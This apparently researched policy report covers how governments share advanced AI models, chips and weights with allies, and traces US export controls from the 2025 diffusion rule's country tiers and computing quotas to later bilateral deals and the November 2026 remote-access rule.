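# Sharing Advanced AI with Allies While Preventing Its Uncontrolled Spread

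## What can be shared, and why a government would share some of it and withhold the rest

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and a similarly small number supply the specialised chips that train and run them. Governments of the leading states can therefore influence who else gets the technology. Selective diffusion means sharing it with chosen partners while withholding it from others. Proliferation is its spread to actors whom the supplier did not choose or can no longer control. A shipment can begin as selective diffusion and become proliferation, for example when a partner state buys chips with the supplier's approval and a local reseller then passes them to a third country (an "onward transfer").

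The usual legal tool is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include any shipment or transmission out of the country, and also the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind is informally called a "deemed export", and it does not apply to permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient's nationality. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a piece of controlled technical data. Sending it to a Canadian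 in Canada may require no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may count as a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal outright.

Developers restricted access to their models before governments took an interest. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners to give outsiders time to study each version, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI. By December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had outlined a closed group of the United States and its main treaty allies, with licences for chips, large computing clusters and model weights. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates would be outside the group. A US rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers along similar lines. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic kept a new model,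 Mythos, off general sale because it was good at breaking into software.

### Four forms of sharing, by how easily the supplier can take them back

Hosted access is the easiest form of sharing to withdraw. The model runs on the provider's machines, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over a network without holding a copy. The provider can see and record what each account asks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customer data from Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, for 30 days to study attempts to get round those safeguards. A provider can close one account in minutes, and closing all of them takes little longer. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order covering Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m., and announced the same day that it was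 disabling both for every customer. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

This control has gaps. Users can lie about who and where they are, as Just Security points out, and a provider that sees a request may not see what the customer does with the reply. No one can take back an answer, and a customer who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a technique known as distillation.

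Early access for safety testing is usually a form of hosted access. A government institute or an outside evaluator gets a model before release and looks for dangerous abilities and for holes in the safeguards. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both took part in such tests in the weeks before Fable 5 came out. The supplier can end the access at any time, but the testers keep what they learned. The right to this access varies by jurisdiction. RUSI contrasts the EU's AI Act with a US executive order of June 2026. The Act gives the European AI Office published powers to demand information and run evaluations, while the order sets up a voluntary preview for the US government, ahead of every other country, for models above a classified threshold. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly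 finished the detailed framework in August and did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States would lose something too, because shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone would need in a shared crisis, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues.

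Chips are harder to take back. Their owner can train new models or run existing ones, including models from the supplier's rivals, and the supplier can see little of this after delivery. Nvidia, the leading designer, has been developing software that would help locate its data-centre chips and track their power use, memory, errors and configuration, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* describes it as opt-in and unable to switch anything off. Smugglers would presumably not opt in. Some policymakers want a remote off-switch in the hardware itself. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its chips have none and never should, because hackers would target a built-in control. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that answer because it sells chips abroad, but the example it cites is sound, since the built-in government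 access in the Clipper Chip, a US encryption scheme of 1993, did turn out to have fundamental flaws.

Once chips are delivered, the supplier can still withhold future shipments, software patches, repairs and technical help. An installed cluster keeps running without these, but it falls behind as parts fail and newer chips appear, so this leverage takes months or years to have much effect. A government that wants faster control can have its partners rent computing power from data centres that its own companies run. The provider can then cut them off much as it would cut off users of a hosted model.

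Nobody can take back model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, once they have been shared. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards or study it to build a competitor, all without the developer's involvement or knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls public release of weights "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Even a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither add protections to its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, nor revoke access to them after release. A private transfer to one trusted ally presents a similar problem, because even if the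 contract demands deletion, the supplier has no reliable way of knowing that the last copy is gone.

Even after their weights are released, the largest models need a great deal of computing power to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A state that gives away weights but withholds chips therefore keeps some control, though mostly over actors with few resources.

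### One model, a power grid and an attacker

Suppose a model is very good at finding mistakes in software. An electricity company runs its control rooms and remote equipment on software that utilities in other countries also use. The model reads the code, finds a flaw that would let an outsider take over the machine with a carefully built message, and explains how. An engineer at the utility could use the explanation to fix the flaw, and an intruder could use it to break in. Both need the same analysis from the model, and nobody can tell from the code alone which of them is asking. According to Anthropic, the supposed bypass behind the June order consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which is a request a defender would also make.

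Mythos, one such model, went first to the members of Project Glasswing. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing* describes the project as a coalition of 12 large technology companies that would find critical flaws before attackers did and fix them. Anthropic later reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power and water companies. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access.

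After a flaw is found, however, someone still has to write a fix and every operator has to install it, while an attacker needs only one operator who hasn't. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that existing patching systems often cannot keep up with the flaws people already report. Semafor relays a warning that hackers have probably already penetrated infrastructure networks and are waiting, and that some grids serving American military bases belong to small municipal utilities with one person working on IT. A utility like that would struggle to use a login to a powerful model, and might well let someone steal it.

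For such places, a government can share the model's findings but keep the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that on 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to send prioritised warnings and fixes to federal agencies and private companies. A similar service for allies is technically possible. It would leave an attacker much less to steal than sharing the model would, but the ally would have to trust the supplier to report every flaw promptly.

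### The case for sharing

A leading state has selfish reasons to protect its allies' networks, since its own troops and companies depend on them. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of work at the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis list shared defensive tools as one geopolitical motive for sharing, along with winning influence in emerging markets and making it seem less damaging to lose a race to build AI. They think defensive applications probably carry fewer risks than other things a state might share.

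Sharing also brings in revenue from foreign customers, which helps pay for the next generation of models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* adds that widely sharing models below the frontier spreads American standards and deepens dependence on American platforms. A government can also offer access in exchange for commitments, such as a partner's promise to adopt common safety rules. The dependence argument is weaker for chips than for hosted models, because selling the hardware does not guarantee a market for American models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* observes that many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips.

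Fairness is another reason to share, up to a limit. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk exclusion from the benefits. But it concludes only that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of open release for models not capable enough to be dangerous, which does little to support releasing the most advanced models. Clare and colleagues describe how rich states or companies could instead share the proceeds, for example through a global fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends. Dividends would not spread dangerous capabilities, but they also would not help recipients build or steer the technology, which many governments say they want to do.

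The last argument is that buyers who cannot get American AI will get someone else's or build their own. An article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a platform that gives users access to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. It suggests that American restrictions may have hastened this rise by pushing China to build cheap models and give them away. These figures may not reflect the wider market, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service for switching between models, and the data exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Price alone could also explain much of the rise. Still, governments are also choosing Chinese models. RUSI cites Singapore, whose national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

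### The case for withholding

Misuse is the most immediate worry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes several defences against terrorists and other rogue actors that closely match the forms of sharing: track chips and stop smuggling, keep dangerous weights from spreading, and block rogue users from dangerous capabilities. Hosted access needs the third because a user can extract a good deal from a model without having its weights. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to public models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that US law would probably treat as controlled in at least one category of weaponry. The testers built nothing to check whether the answers were right, so the result is clearer evidence of a legal problem than of a military one. But they also did not try to trick the models into answering,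 and Anthropic itself suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to such tricks.

Theft gets easier as the number of holders grows. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) favours a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies, but concedes that the US government may fear more espionage and sabotage if allies take part. He replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its allies in NATO and AUKUS (its pact with Britain and Australia), under strict vetting. He offers the Joint Strike Fighter programme as a model, in which allies have limited access and the US government has first access to the advanced capabilities. The comparison is more useful for vetting than for theft, because a thief can copy model weights in an afternoon and leave the original in place,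 which is not possible with a fighter aircraft.

AI systems that raise productivity can also speed up intelligence analysis and military planning, so a state that shares its best model gives up part of its lead over rivals and over allies that may not remain allies. It also loses control over how the model is later used. A partner might use a model bought for hospitals to surveil its own citizens, and if the partner has the weights, the supplier may never find out.

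The Stimson Center, however, argues that restriction gains very little time. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, which means they would reach the April 2026 frontier between October 2026 and January 2027. It also argues that tight control concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and takes money and attention away from repairing weak systems. This is a strong objection to permanent withholding but a weaker one to a delay, because several months are useful if defenders use them to patch systems. Stimson itself allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

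Chicago Policy Review proposes sharing everything below the frontier widely while keeping the most advanced systems under "controlled, revocable access". This appeals to suppliers, which explains why so much current policy favours hosting models rather than handing over their weights. But Clare and colleagues note that a state seeking technological independence will see dependence on a supplier as a drawback, while the supplier may see it as a benefit. When the June order took effect, foreign reaction centred on an American "kill switch" far more than on what the models could do, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Washington lifted the controls within weeks, but the Commerce Department can still revoke access, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners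 should take part in setting such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

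## Country tiers and computing quotas: the 2025 US diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. The rule waived or relaxed that requirement depending on where the buyer was, who owned it and how much computing power it wanted. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

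Since October 2022 BIS had focused on keeping advanced chips, even in small numbers, out of China and other countries it distrusted. The diffusion rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to everyone else. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also argued that exporting an advanced model, or the means to make one, raised the risk of theft, even if the export went to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. But BIS did not want to stop exports, because it thought American developers might need large data centres abroad to stay ahead and foreign companies might find good uses for AI that American ones would miss.

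### Three tiers, and why ownership counted

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which soon became known as tiers. The allied tier had 18 members besides the United States. Ten were in the EU: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS judged that all 18 governments had measures to stop advanced technology leaking out, and that companies from these countries would use AI in ways that served common security and foreign policy interests. The tier excluded the other 17 EU members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, even though all three belong to NATO. It also excluded Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland.

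At the other end, the embargoed tier consisted of Macau and the countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. It included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The middle tier was every other country, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

BIS gave its licensing officers a default decision for each tier. Applications from the allied tier had a presumption of approval, so officials would approve them unless they found a reason not to. Most allied buyers did not need to apply. Instead, they signed a one-time certificate promising not to resell the chips outside the allied tier or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. Applications from the embargoed tier had a presumption of denial, as before. Applications from the middle tier had a presumption of approval until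 the country had used up its quota, after which BIS would refuse them.

To buy chips without a licence, a company had to be located in an allied country, and both it and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, had to be headquartered in one. A data centre in Frankfurt qualified if its owner was German. An Indian owner would have had to apply for a licence, and a Chinese owner would have faced the same presumption of denial as for a data centre in China. If BIS had looked only at location, a Chinese company could have set up a German subsidiary and ordered chips as a German customer. BIS thought Chinese companies were already doing roughly this elsewhere.

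The two halves of the test could conflict. If a German company wanted to build in Brazil, one paragraph of the rule gave it a presumption of approval because of its headquarters, while the next applied Brazil's quota to shipments to Brazil. BIS's introduction suggests that headquarters counted for more, but a company about to sign a contract for several thousand chips would have wanted an explicit provision in the rule.

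### The arithmetic of the quotas

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a measure it was already using to decide which chips to control. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, which counts as two operations. Chip makers normally advertise the doubled figure, so TPP is usually the advertised speed times the bit length. The calculation uses a chip's speed on ordinary ("dense") data, not the higher speeds that makers quote for data with many zeros.

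Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, but its TPP is nearly the same (989 × 16 = 15,824). Without this multiplication, a chip would look twice as powerful whenever it worked with numbers half the size. The worldwide licence requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, and also covered some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

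Every country in the middle tier, including both India and Iceland, had the same cap of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. That equals about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS almost certainly started from 50,000 H100s and converted that to TPP, since other limits in the rule equal very nearly 1,700, 16,000 and 40,000 H100s.

Each country's quota limited the stock of chips there, counting only those that BIS had licensed since the start of 2025. A chip that broke or left the country stopped counting. Applicants had to show a purchase order for the exact quantity they wanted, and licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. These rules would have made it harder for one company to reserve a country's quota without using it.

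According to BIS, the quota would let buyers in these countries develop any model short of the frontier. On paper it allowed somewhat more. A government that put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster could reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the rule began to control a model's weights, in about 58 days. This assumes the cluster ran at 40 percent of the chips' advertised 16-bit speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, or about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. In practice several companies would have shared the quota and the chips would have arrived over three years, so no single buyer was likely to get that far.

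A cap set in TPP stays fixed as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, which came after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, so a cap of 790 million TPP allows only about 21,900 of them. The country has as much computing power as before, and probably spends less on electricity and buildings to run it, but it falls further behind everyone without a cap. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models several-fold each year. If the largest cluster tripled in size every year, a cap equal to half its size at the start of 2025 would equal one eighteenth of its size two years later. BIS planned to review the quotas annually and did not set any beyond 2027.

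TPP also measures only arithmetic speed. A chip's speed in running a trained model also depends a good deal on how quickly it can fetch data from memory, and two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in memory bandwidth. A later BIS rule on sales to the embargoed countries limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

### Exceptions, doubling and approved companies

The cap applied by default, but BIS offered several ways to get more than a share of it. This table converts the main limits into numbers of chips.

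| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country cap after doubling | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Nationally approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| Nationally approved company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 140,700 |

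The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed any buyer outside the embargoed tier, and without a parent there, to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Running at 40 percent of its advertised speed, a cluster of that size would need nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations, so one such buyer posed little risk. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a company could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

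These chips did not count towards the country cap either, because BIS counted only chips it had licensed. Thirty unrelated buyers in one country could therefore together receive more in a year, without any licence, than the cap allowed the country for all three years. Gathering those chips in one place afterwards would have broken the rule, since the exception did not cover transfers within a country, but BIS would have had to detect it.

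A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent if it assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The rule included a list for such governments, but the list was empty when BIS published it.

The largest amounts were for validated end users, companies that BIS approved in advance so that they did not need a licence for each shipment. A company from anywhere outside the embargoed tier could seek national approval, which covered its data centres in one country. It had to meet detailed security standards, and its government had to have an arrangement with Washington. Each approved company got its own quota, which rose each quarter from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to eight times as much in 2027. BIS estimated how big a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models and set these quotas about 12 months, or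 one generation, behind that estimate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an approved company's chips did not count toward the country's cap. So by 2027, one nationally approved company could have held more than six times as much computing power as all the licensed buyers in its country combined, and there could be several such companies. BIS said it hoped the caps would encourage companies to qualify. The cap limited companies that stayed outside the approval system, but it hardly mattered to a company willing to let the US inspect its records and facilities.

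Companies from the United States and the allied tier could apply for universal approval, which let them build data centres almost anywhere without a separate authorisation for each country. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the allied tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

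For an American cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s, that meant keeping at least 500,000 in the United States, with up to 250,000 across the middle tier and up to 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, such as India. A single American company could therefore install more in India than India's own cap allowed. Because these limits were percentages, they grew with the company, while the country's cap stayed fixed. Middle-tier countries could host plenty of computing power as long as most of it belonged to companies from the United States or the allied tier, which would presumably answer to the US government in a dispute.

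### Closed weights above 10^26 operations

The rule also created BIS's first control on model weights. A developer needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

BIS used the amount of computation needed to train a model as a proxy for the model's ability. For a given model design, more computation generally means better performance, and developers set a computing budget before training, so they would know in advance whether a model would cross the threshold. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers could supply them, which made controlling them pointless. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make activities that threaten national security, such as building weapons,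 much easier.

Ownership mattered even more for model weights than for chips. A company headquartered in the allied tier could receive the weights without a licence and store them in a middle-tier country if the building met certain security standards. A company from the middle tier faced a presumption of denial wherever it was located. BIS was stricter about weights than about chips because nobody can recall a stolen copy, so a single theft would be enough to lose control of them.

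BIS claimed authority over model weights that foreign developers produced without American involvement if they used advanced chips made with US technology, which in practice meant nearly all chips capable of training such models. The control did not restrict hosted access, so a bank in São Paulo could use the best American model but could not obtain its weights.

BIS exempted open-weight models for several reasons, most of them about conditions at the time. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies built products on them, including many of the leading translation tools. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for the moment. A developer could also train an open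 model further without falling under the control if the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the original amount, whichever was higher.

Oddly, a developer could publish its weights for anyone to download, including in China, without a licence, but needed one to send the same file privately to a bank in Warsaw. BIS would have answered that developers of the most advanced models were not publishing their weights and had commercial reasons not to start.

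The exemption also affected the control on closed models, because BIS did not require a licence for closed weights less capable than the best open-weight model, since a thief could download the better model instead. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, as Nathan Lambert estimated in 2026, the rule would by then have protected a closed model's weights for less than a year after its release. That may have been long enough to be useful, but it is much less protection than a worldwide licence requirement suggests.

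### The argument over the rule

Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule when it came out, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 formal comments. TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports* reports that chip designers and cloud companies then lobbied for months, and that a few people in the security world backed the rule but lost.

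Governments in the middle tier resented their placement. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said it was concerned about limits on some EU member states, which share a single market with the members that faced none. The Trump administration later said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

The main reply is that, under the rule's text, small orders needed no licence, hosted access was unrestricted, a government could double its cap, and a company could avoid the cap by qualifying for approval. BIS thought that most trade would continue as before. This is a fair answer to a country worried about running short of chips, and many middle-tier countries had no prospect of using 50,000 H100s by 2027. It does less to satisfy a country concerned about its rank, since Poland, for example, might have received every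 chip it wanted and still objected to having to apply when Spain did not.

Companies warned that customers delayed by American paperwork would turn to Chinese suppliers, but that depended on China having enough good chips to sell. A month before the diffusion rule, BIS had tightened its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on the equipment for making advanced chips, to limit Chinese production. The warning was therefore probably exaggerated in the short run. It was more serious over three years, because a published list of capped countries would have shown Chinese manufacturers where to look for customers once they had chips to spare.

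The officials who scrapped the rule were worried about Chinese chips too. Nextgov reports that on the day they announced its end, they issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. This threatened buyers of Chinese chips, whereas the Biden administration's rule had restricted what American companies could sell to these countries.

The critics were largely right about the administrative burden. The published rule runs to 41 dense pages. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS, under its new leadership, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to stifle American innovation. The old leadership had expected only about 800 extra submissions and estimated that a standard application would take about half an hour, which comes to some 400 hours of paperwork worldwide. That total leaves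 out the lawyers, security work, yearly outside audits and twice-yearly chip counts that an approved company would have needed.

Defenders could say that only a global licence requirement would let BIS see where the chips were going, and that three years of published quotas gave companies something to plan around. BIS also promised to decide complete applications for universal approval within 30 days, as appropriate. The government scrapped the rule before companies had to comply with it, so it is hard to know whether BIS could have kept that promise, whether capped countries would have turned to China, or whether the caps would have reduced smuggling.

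### The end of the rule in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It also promised to repeal the rule formally and issue a replacement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) points out that Commerce wrote on a web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF that it had "initiated" one.

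Commerce had not formally repealed the diffusion rule, which would normally require publishing another regulation. It came closest in early 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and that the rule's withdrawal was public by 13 March. An earlier official notice had said that the rule would rescind "portions" of the diffusion framework and put a more streamlined one in its place.

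Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. If it did, Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which can strike down new rules through a special procedure. Commerce replied that the press release only began a longer process and informed the public of how the department intended to use its discretion.

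In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that Commerce did not have to submit the planned repeal to Congress, because it was not yet a final act. The order not to enforce was different because it was definite, applied to everyone and cancelled duties that companies would otherwise have had. Commerce had also weakened its own case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

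The diffusion rule was unenforced but never formally repealed, at least until the summer of 2026. GAO found it still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US rules, and still legally in effect. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* also found no formal repeal. CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, still had the instructions for exporters to countries with a TPP quota in its copy of the regulations, last checked on 26 August 2026.

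Exporters have treated the rule as void since May 2025, and the Trump administration has turned to deals with individual countries. But an instruction to staff not to enforce the rule is easier to reverse than a repeal. As long as the text stays in the regulations, a later administration could presumably start enforcing it. BIS calculated the rule's quotas for 2025 chips, and they run out at the end of 2027.

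## Country-by-country deals, export packages and the Pax Silica coalition

The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when BIS repealed most of it. By then the Trump administration had spent a year and a half allotting chips by other means. It made deals with individual governments, set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, and recruited partner states into a coalition called Pax Silica. A partner's benefit from any of these depends partly on whether its companies would otherwise need an export licence.

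### Who needs a licence in December 2026

The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS returned to its earlier chip controls after it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to Macau and to countries on three BIS lists: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). BIS exempted countries also on its lists of closer partners, A:5 and A:6. Most other countries could buy freely, including Poland and much of the diffusion rule's middle tier. Exports to companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence wherever the companies were, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance of 31 May.

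The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored these older requirements to the regulations in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and added new ones. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will end up with someone else. Companies with an American parent can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter files reports.

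The rule also covers customers who rent chips. In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it was barred from buying them. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

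| Buyer | Licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Company in most countries, such as Poland or Japan, without a parent in an embargoed country | No |
| Company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless it has an American parent and the exporter files reports |
| Buyer in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, except government agencies and companies that BIS has named |
| Company in another D:1 or D:4 country | Yes, unless the country is also on list A:5 or A:6 |
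| Company from China, Macau or another embargoed country, including its foreign subsidiaries | Yes, anywhere |
| Data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to such companies | Yes, anywhere |

Exports that require a licence can still be approved, even those to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for Chinese buyers, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which rules out the B200.

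The repeal also removed the control on closed model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. US rules on sharing with allies now mostly cover chips and contain little about weights.

The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS said in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. BIS normally writes its own rules, so this suggests that partners seeking better terms may need to talk to officials outside the Commerce Department as well.

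### The draft that sorted purchases by size

Early in 2026 BIS considered a different system that would have sorted purchases by size. Bloomberg reported on the draft on 5 March, and *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the draft's three levels. The Fudan analysis is openly critical of American policy, but it takes these details from Western news reports.

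Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have qualified for a licence exception with conditions. Buyers of larger clusters would have needed US government approval before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose the data centre's purpose and who was renting its computing power. Above 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

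These levels would have applied worldwide. A German company that could have bought chips with a signed certificate under the diffusion rule would have had to explain its business model to the US government. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, said the draft could help stop chips from spreading, but worried that the government wanted to use global licensing as leverage over allies. Shares in Nvidia and AMD fell by about 2 percent, and a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views. The draft was apparently the rule that BIS had withdrawn from White House review by 13 March.

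### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had already accepted such an exchange. In May 2025, the month the Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule, the UAE and the United States agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. According to Fudan University, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

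In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Accounts of the decision leave it unclear whether that limit applied to each company or to both together. If each chip is counted as a B200, 35,000 chips equal 1.26 billion TPP. If each company could buy the full amount, each country received about 1.6 times the three-year quota the diffusion rule would have allowed it. If the companies split the amount evenly, each country received about 80 percent of that quota. Either way, the Gulf states got a large allotment early, but one that would have been possible under the old rule and its exceptions.

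An authorisation sets a ceiling on purchases, and there is no reliable public count of how many of these chips have arrived. The bargain is therefore hard to judge, because the headline figures on both sides are promises. The UAE's promise averages $140 billion a year over a decade. BIS values the UAE's existing direct investment in the United States at a little over $1 trillion, so keeping the promise would mean more than doubling that total in ten years.

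BIS put much of the Emirati deal into law in July 2026. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took the UAE off two lists of countries of concern for chemical, biological and missile technology and added it to list A:5. Japan and South Korea are also on that list (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*).

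For chips, however, BIS did not treat the UAE like Japan. A Japanese company can generally buy advanced chips without a licence, while an Emirati one can do so only if BIS has approved it by name. The approved buyers fall into three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
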